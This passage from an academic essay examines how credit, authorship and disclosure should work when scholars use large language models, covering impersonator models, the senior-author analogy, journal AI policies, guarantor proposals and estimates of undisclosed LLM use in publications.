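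They make an exception for scholars with impairments, who they say should be able to claim credit even if the model does "the lion's share of the work". They present this exception as a matter of policy, justified by fairness and inclusion, so it departs from the principle that credit follows contribution. One could instead defend it within that principle by counting the effort and sacrifice that writing demands of someone who can barely type as part of the contribution. But the scholar in Nyholm's example, whose model does everything, would then get little credit.

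For everyone else, credit in proportion to co-creation is an attractive rule but difficult to apply. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that, in earlier studies, people's sense of how far they were the author of a text differed from their measured contribution, so Anna's own estimate of her share may be unreliable even if she is honest. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a calculation:

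human share = I(x; y) / I(y)

Here x is the person's input and y is the finished text. I(y), the text's self-information, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would produce it unprompted, so a less probable text has a higher value. I(x; y), the mutual information, is how much that value falls once the input is known. If a text carries 1,000 bits on its own and 600 bits given Anna's prompt, her prompt accounts for the other 400, so her share is 40 percent.

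The formula measures how far a prompt determines a text, which is only part of co-creation. Anna could raise her score by pasting someone else's article into the prompt. If she spent a week checking every claim in the draft and found nothing to change, her score would stay the same, even though the makers of AUTOGEN want to reward that kind of care.

### The senior author analogy

*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) develops the comparison with laboratory heads into a full argument by describing two professors. One gives a postdoc named Charlie the basic idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some representative citations. Charlie writes a draft, then revises it after the professor evaluates it critically and asks for changes. She confirms that the argument is good, the citations are accurate and the paper contributes to the field, and she signs as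 senior author without having written a word. The other professor does the same, but her Charlie is an LLM, and both professors disclose who did what.

The postdoc's supervisor meets all four ICMJE criteria, since she helped conceive the work, revised it critically, approved it and accepted responsibility for it. The LLM user made the same contribution, so she is an author too. Anyone who rejects this must either find a relevant difference between the two professors or tighten the criteria, which would deny authorship to many researchers who now receive it. Hurshman and colleagues can accept revised criteria, and object only to holding LLM users to a stricter standard than heads of laboratories.

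Hurshman and colleagues do not say that scholars should work this way, and they grant that journals may have good reasons to discourage it, such as protecting jobs and mentoring for junior researchers. Their claim also does not help Anna, who supplied a thesis but only skimmed the draft, because they say that some irresponsible users do not count as authors. The asymmetry therefore also appears in formal status, since carelessness can disqualify her as an author but would still leave her to blame for the invented study.

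Meeting the conditions also doesn't settle how much credit an author deserves, because authorship is all or nothing while credit comes in degrees. This paper shares three of its four authors with the asymmetry paper, and the two are compatible if someone who uses an LLM can be a genuine author but deserve only modest praise. Hurshman and colleagues themselves think an LLM user is probably less of an author than someone who conceives and writes a paper alone.

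The analogy is weakest when it comes to bylines. Charlie is listed first and the postdoc's supervisor last, which tells readers roughly who did what. The LLM user is listed alone and so appears to have done both jobs. Hurshman and colleagues recognize that this is unfair to the supervisor, who did the same work as the LLM user for a smaller share of the recognition, and they treat the unfairness as a practical reason to list the LLM as an author. But it also counts against their analogy as a guide to credit, because a lone name on a philosophy paper has traditionally meant that this person worked out the argument and wrote it down.

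The two professors also need to do different amounts of checking. A supervisor can rely on a competent postdoc to answer for his own part, but nobody else can answer for the LLM's part, so its user must vouch for everything. Hurshman and colleagues use this difference to argue that a user who does check everything may be more of an author than the supervisor. *Judgements of research co-created by generative AI* reports an experiment in which people rated delegating research to an LLM as less morally acceptable than delegating it to a person (d = −0.78) and had less trust in the scientist who did it to oversee future projects (d = −0.80). These ratings concern whether scientists should delegate to an LLM, so they are compatible with the claim that a scientist who does is still an author.

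Credit also depends on the discipline. Hurshman and colleagues concede that using an LLM may conflict more deeply with authorship in poetry and literary prose, where finding the words is much of the work. Wording matters less in ethics than in a poem, but more than in a report of a vaccine trial. Hurshman and colleagues also cite figures showing that empirical papers in bioethics had about three authors on average and conceptual papers 1.35, so the custom of senior authorship is weakest for conceptual papers, which bioethicists mostly write alone. In these papers, deciding how to state a distinction is often the same task as drawing it, so a professor who leaves the wording to a model may also be leaving it some of the thinking.

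Better models could also make the conditions harder to meet. The professor in the example supplies the thesis, the structure and the citations, but in Zohny's 2025 series of posts, o3 chose the news story and worked out the analysis itself. A scholar who only approves such work has contributed nothing to its conception, so the analogy doesn't support calling her its author, however carefully she checks it.

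In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Udo Schuklenk (2026), a longtime editor of the journal *Bioethics*, wants journals to judge the work, require a named guarantor, and let funders and hiring committees find out who deserves credit. But those committees know less than the journal does about how a paper came to be, and many of them rely on counting publications. Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2026), in *Opinion paper*, warn that AI may affect what researchers count when they measure science, including authors and references.

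### Credit for the output of impersonator models

In his 2023 commentary, Zohny defends the use of impersonator models but does not say who deserves credit for what they write. The makers of AUTOGEN say it would be "problematic" for them to claim authorship of a piece produced by a model trained on Nyholm's work, and less problematic for Nyholm to do so. They do not explain why, but the asymmetry argument suggests a reason. A user who trains a model on her own articles can at least point to the effort she put into them, but the user of an impersonator model did not write the articles it was trained on.

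The scholar whose articles were used to train the model does not necessarily deserve the credit. Nyholm's reasoning about Kripke implies that a new paper a model writes in Kripke's style is not Kripke's achievement. If Anna trains a model on Derek Parfit's publications and only skims what it writes, the result may be a good paper for which neither she nor Parfit deserves much praise. If credit is proportional to co-creation, she would earn a share by doing substantial work on the draft, regardless of whose articles the model was trained on.

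This creates a difficulty for Zohny's reply to the Matthew effect, though neither he nor his critics raise it. Training models on leading figures' publications would help junior scholars produce papers, but academic careers depend on recognition. Participants in Britain, the United States and Singapore gave Robin 14 to 18 points more credit for using a model trained on Robin's own writing. If people judged academic papers the same way, a senior scholar with a personalized model would keep most of her credit, while a junior scholar with an impersonator model would get as little credit as someone using ChatGPT, or less. The senior scholar's advantage would return even if their papers were equally good. Earp and colleagues did not test impersonator models, so this is a prediction.

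Zohny might answer that personal credit is not what matters most. He does not apply his trade-off between rewarding work and faster discovery to credit, but we can infer how it would apply. If scholarship exists to advance knowledge, credit is useful mainly as an incentive and as a guide to whom to fund or trust. A university could then praise Anna for choosing good questions and checking drafts thoroughly, because those habits produce reliable papers. It would not need to ask how much of the prose she wrote. It would still blame her for the invented study, because false citations mislead other researchers.

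Zohny's other commitments limit how far he could take this view. He dislikes the prospect of assembly-line scholarship, so he gives some weight to what scholarship is like for the people who do it. His case for impersonator models also appeals to fairness between junior and senior scholars, and that appeal would be much weaker if it did not matter who gets the credit.

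## Who may be named as author, and what must be disclosed

### Why journals exclude AI authors

Anna may deserve little credit for a paper that a model drafted, but only she can be named as its author. According to the summary in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose standards influence academic journals, holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Journals have largely followed. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* covers 100 journals, of which 84 mention AI in their instructions. Of those 84, 78 prohibit AI authors, none permits them, and 79 require authors to disclose AI use.

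The ICMJE likewise tells authors to disclose whether and how they used AI, and tells editors to ask. It generally accepts AI for spelling and grammar, judges AI-generated content case by case, and warns editors that some authors will not admit to using it.

Bioethics editors have given a second reason for the ban. In *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies*, Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2024) concede that the argument from accountability can look like mere stipulation. A model might one day write as well as a person and still be ineligible for authorship because only persons can be morally responsible. They defend the stipulation by saying that their journals exist partly to sustain a community of people who think responsibly about ethical issues. In Zohny's trade-off between rewarding work and faster discovery, someone who cared only about discovery would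 have no use for this second reason and would have to rely on accountability alone to defend the ban.

Neil Levy (2024), a philosopher at Macquarie University and at Zohny's centre in Oxford, argues against that defence in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. He agrees that an AI cannot answer for a paper, but argues that many human authors cannot either. The person who analyses the data in a large trial may barely understand the hypothesis, and when research is spread over many sites and specialities, nobody may be able to vouch for the whole. Applied literally, the ICMJE criteria would deny these people authorship too.

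One could read the ICMJE's accountability criterion more loosely, as a duty to make sure that somebody investigates any problem. Levy finds this too weak, because a research coordinator with no part in the study could do it. This objection is not decisive, because an author must meet all four criteria, and the coordinator would fail the ones about contributing and drafting. The looser reading also excludes an LLM, which has no standing to promise that a problem will be investigated.

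Levy sees three ways forward:

- Journals could drop accountability, in which case some AIs may already qualify as authors.
- They could enforce it strictly and create a lesser status, "authorship-lite", for everyone else. Many important papers would then have no full author.
- They could make each author accountable only for his or her own contribution.

He calls the last option the least disruptive because it keeps most current human authors and excludes AIs. But for a paper like Anna's, it leaves open who must take responsibility for the model's part.

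### The guidelines of 2024

*Guidelines for ethical use and acknowledgement of large language models* (Porsdam Mann, Vazirani and colleagues, 2024) fills that gap by setting three conditions for using LLMs in academic writing, all of which a paper must meet. Zohny is not among its seven authors, who include Earp, Savulescu, Mateo Aboy, Timo Minssen and Glenn Cohen. Porsdam Mann describes the conditions as the group's own proposals, with no institutional authority.

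Human vetting means the authors check and guarantee everything the model contributes. Porsdam Mann, interviewed by Sjøgren in *Using artificial intelligence to write scientific articles can be ethical* (2025), advises scholars to treat the model as they would a junior author whose work they must answer for. Anna is therefore accountable for the model's part as well as her own.

Substantial human contribution means each author must add something that matters, such as text, ideas or data. CeBIL (2024), the Copenhagen research centre where Porsdam Mann works, specifies that merely processing AI output does not count. Porsdam Mann takes this standard from the ICMJE and sees no reason to raise it for people who use LLMs. He says researchers who run experiments will nearly always meet it, but a philosopher who has a model write an entire article might not. He also allows that writing good prompts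 may be a substantial contribution, which makes the condition easier to meet than it first appears.

Acknowledgment requires authors always to disclose that they used an LLM and for what purpose. They have to name the model and explain how they used it only if readers need this to reproduce, evaluate or understand the argument. Porsdam Mann opposes requiring authors to publish every prompt and edit, because he expects that researchers would then hide their use. He is stricter about data. If a model estimates the number of bears in Norway, or simulates the participants in a psychology experiment, readers must know where the data came from.

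The guidelines include a template, the LLM Use Acknowledgement, which authors can quote when they submit a paper to state that they have met the conditions. The University of Oxford's *New ethical framework to help navigate use of AI in academic research* presents it as a way to make compliance easier. Editors have to take this assurance about the authors' conduct on trust. A factual record of AI use can be just as short. Hurshman and colleagues, for example, declare in their paper on senior authorship that they used GPT-5 to help format one box and used AI for nothing else.

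### Two difficult cases

Suppose Anna trains an impersonator model on the articles of a living colleague and has it draft a paper. She can meet the vetting condition by checking the draft thoroughly, including against those articles. Whether she meets the contribution condition depends on what she adds, since her colleague's articles are not her contribution. It is less clear what the acknowledgment condition requires. "I used a fine-tuned LLM to draft this paper" discloses the tool and its purpose, but not whose work it was trained on. Readers arguably need the colleague's name to evaluate the paper, so that they know where to look for borrowed arguments. None of the three conditions concerns the colleague's permission, so they are compatible with Zohny's position on this point.

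The bioethics editors are less accommodating. They warn that a paper generated by a model trained on a living author's work and style "could harm that author and undermine the community's trust", and that it would raise questions of plagiarism even if nobody could trace any passage. Their statement appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in March 2024, five months after the same journal published Zohny's defence of such models. They do not explain what the harm would be, and they ask for disclosure rather than a ban. But Zohny's copyright argument does not rebut their warning, because a practice can be legal and still damage trust among colleagues.

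A scholar who only supervises prompts may or may not qualify as an author, depending on what the prompts contain. Prompts as detailed as the professor's in the senior author analogy may be enough. If she only asks for a paper on organ donation and then checks the references, she has contributed little beyond vetting the output. The ICMJE would not accept her oversight in place of a larger contribution. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* lists general supervision of a research group among the activities that do not make someone an author under the ICMJE's recommendations.

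Zohny has not applied the guidelines to his own experiments. The posts that o3 wrote for his 2025 blog series would fail the contribution condition if he presented them as his own papers, however clearly he labelled them. His ADEPT preprint would probably pass, because he designed the system.

Ryan (2026), in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, proposes a separate category, the "Research-Discovery Report", for work like the o3 series. The scholar would be the author of a report about what a model produced, and would submit the prompts, model names and method. Ryan thinks that a scholar who submits generated text as its author makes a false or very misleading claim, and that disclosing the text's source does not correct this. The 2024 guidelines lead to a similar result for a different reason, which is that acknowledgment cannot make up for a missing contribution.

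Zohny's hopes for scholarship mostly fit the three conditions. The scholars he likens to pilots in his milder future could meet all three, but those he likens to assembly-line workers would fail the vetting condition. A journal that applied that condition would have to reject their papers even if the findings were true. Zohny draws neither conclusion himself.

A less obvious conflict is over whether an idea's origin matters. Porsdam Mann says it doesn't as long as the idea advances science, and that an idea supported by argument requires only an acknowledgment that the author used an LLM. Zohny's concern about semantic plagiarism suggests that it does, since he wants software to find the earlier work and cite it.

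### How much authors should disclose

The philosophy journal *Ethics* adopted an AI policy in December 2025. According to the text in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, an author who asks a chatbot for objections and presents them as her own commits plagiarism. Crediting the chatbot may not be enough, because the objection may come from a person whose work was in the training data. The policy compares this to crediting a colleague who passed on an objection that John Rawls had made. Authors may have to find the human source and cite it. If they cannot find it, they should add a note saying that they first came across the objection through ChatGPT, and when.

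The editor, Douglas Portmore, explained in the comments that the policy allows more than some readers had feared. An author who has ChatGPT tidy her own awkward sentence is not taking credit for someone else's work, but she should disclose it if she has a model write the code for a diagram.

This policy comes closer than the 2024 guidelines to protecting scholars whose ideas a model repeats without credit. The provenance problem limits what it can achieve, because an honest author may search for an idea's source and find nothing. The policy may also discourage honesty, because it warns that the editors may consider content less publishable if it did not originate with the author. An author who discloses that an objection came from a chatbot therefore risks a rejection that they could avoid by hiding it.

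Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, would require less. Three of the four had signed the bioethics editors' statement, which advises authors to disclose when in doubt. They now want to exempt writing assistance, by which they mean using AI to improve the grammar, style and readability of existing text. Their exemption does not cover new sentences or paragraphs. They argue that:

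- such help is becoming as ordinary as a word processor, which nobody acknowledges;
- a disclosure helps readers evaluate a paper only if it identifies the affected passages, and keeping track of them is impractical;
- editors cannot enforce a duty to disclose, because they cannot reliably detect AI text;
- disclosure may lead reviewers to guess that an author is not a native speaker of English and to judge the paper more harshly.

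The argument from enforcement is too broad, because it would also count against requiring disclosure of generated arguments, which editors cannot reliably detect either. The argument from bias is stronger, and Hosseini and colleagues offer a sensible remedy. Authors who want to disclose would tick boxes for particular uses when they submit, and the journal would reveal the answers only after publication. Zohny has not taken a position on this proposal, but it would protect a benefit he claimed for LLMs in 2023, better access to publication for people whose first language is not English.

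Others want more disclosure. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, calls on journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements, and opens with one of his own. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, and wrote all the text himself. *AI and authorship* sets out a rule requiring authors to give the tool's name, version and provider, the dates of use and the specific tasks.

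The tasks are probably the most useful item on that list. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* notes that "AI was used for manuscript preparation" could describe either language correction or help with a paper's central concepts. According to IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, Robert Braun's essay in *Nature* proposes a framework called CRediT-AI, in which authors specify where AI shaped each human contribution. A philosopher could use such a statement to distinguish prose that a model polished from objections that it supplied.

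Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports a survey in which 74 percent of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use. The publisher updated its guidelines in response. PLOS Medicine (2026) explained its own revised policies in an editorial on December 2.

### Splitting authorship or naming a guarantor

In 2026, Earp and colleagues invited commentaries on authorship and generative AI. Schuklenk, who responded, reports that they expect AI to force scholars to split authorship into its parts and think different kinds of output may need different criteria. He believes they worry about "authorless" papers, for which neither the human nor the model meets the traditional criteria. If journals split authorship, Anna's paper might name her as the source of the thesis and the person accountable for the text, and state that a model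 drafted it.

Schuklenk considers the authorless paper a pseudo-problem. Reviewers judge whether an argument is sound and original, and journals often hide authors' names from them because who wrote the paper is irrelevant to its merits. Editors could not find out how a text was written, because authors' reports cannot be verified and detection software is easy to fool and wrongly flags prose by non-native speakers. A journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches for the claims and sources and accepts professional consequences if they are false. The idea is older than generative AI, and the *Journal of Medical Ethics* already uses the term. Levy's article names him as the guarantor of its content.

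Schuklenk's proposal keeps only one of the three conditions in the 2024 guidelines, vetting. Under it, Anna could publish a paper by an impersonator model after checking it carefully, without revealing whose articles she had used. This rule is the most permissive of those discussed here toward Zohny's impersonator models. It also does the least about his concern over stolen ideas, because Schuklenk would hold plagiarists to account only if they "happen to get caught". Levy's objection applies to guarantors as well, because the guarantor of a large collaboration may have to accept the consequences of errors she could not have found.

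*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* answers the argument from enforcement by pointing to ghostwriting. Journals could never reliably tell whether a clinical investigator or a paid technical writer had written a paper, but this did not make ghostwriting acceptable. The reply is persuasive about honesty, because Anna should not mislead readers about who wrote her paper even if nobody can catch her, but it does not show that editors should spend time investigating such cases.

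A panel of editors took a middle position at a discussion described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026). They cared less about how much text a model had generated than about whether the authors understood the work, had verified it, had made an identifiable intellectual contribution and could answer for every claim. An audience member asked who should get the credit when a powerful system produces correct and creative research but cannot be a co-author, and the panel did not settle the question.

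### How many papers use LLMs, and how many disclose it

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, give the highest recent estimate. They analysed about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 and counted how many contained words that LLMs favour, such as "delves", "potential" and "these". From the trend between 2018 and 2022, they projected how common each word would have been without LLMs. They then calculated a minimum share of papers written or edited with an LLM:

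LLM share ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

Here q is the share of papers that contain the word, and p is the projected share without LLMs. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, against a projected 33 percent. The 17 extra points must come from the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so LLMs had a part in at least a quarter of all abstracts. This is a minimum because many texts edited with an LLM do not contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore searched for groups of words so common in LLM-assisted papers that almost every such paper would contain at least one. Using these groups, they estimated that 77 percent of full papers in 2025 were LLM-assisted, and 89 percent in December.

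The method depends on the projection. If scholars have picked up the models' vocabulary from reading it, the estimate is too high, and if they delete the telltale words, it is too low. The models' word choices also change. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) finds that newer models have abandoned "delve" and that some favour "via" and "beyond" in titles. A word count also doesn't distinguish a sentence corrected by a model from an argument generated entirely by one.

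The 89 percent figure should not be applied to ethics journals. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) examined papers from all fields and found that marker words in 2024 were 3.7 times as common as before in engineering, but only 1.3 times as common in philosophy. He estimates that about 12 percent of all papers in 2024 were LLM-assisted. To get this figure, he took the fastest yearly growth of certain words before ChatGPT, projected it to 2024, and counted how many more papers than projected contained at least two of those words. This method misses LLM-assisted papers that contain fewer than two of the words, or that would have contained them anyway. That helps to explain why Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for biomedical papers in the same year is much higher, at 52 percent.

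Disclosure is much rarer. Gray found 1,551 articles from 2024 that visibly disclosed LLM use, among about 2.6 million in the Web of Science database. If LLMs were involved in a tenth of the 2.6 million, about one in 170 of those visibly disclosed it. The rest do not necessarily violate publishers' rules, because many publishers exempt copyediting and the search would miss a disclosure made only in a cover letter. Surveys suggest a smaller gap. In a 2025 Springer Nature survey that Gray cites, researchers reported not disclosing about half of their LLM use, though they may have understated the share.

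Most disclosures are about minor help. In a small sample that Gray cites, around 80 percent of disclosing authors reported proofreading or editing, and only 3.5 percent reported generating text. Authors seem most open about the help that Hosseini and colleagues would exempt. In the Springer Nature survey, early-career researchers and PhD students left more than three quarters of their use undisclosed. Zohny hopes impersonator models will help junior scholars, but if they used such models, readers would often not find out.
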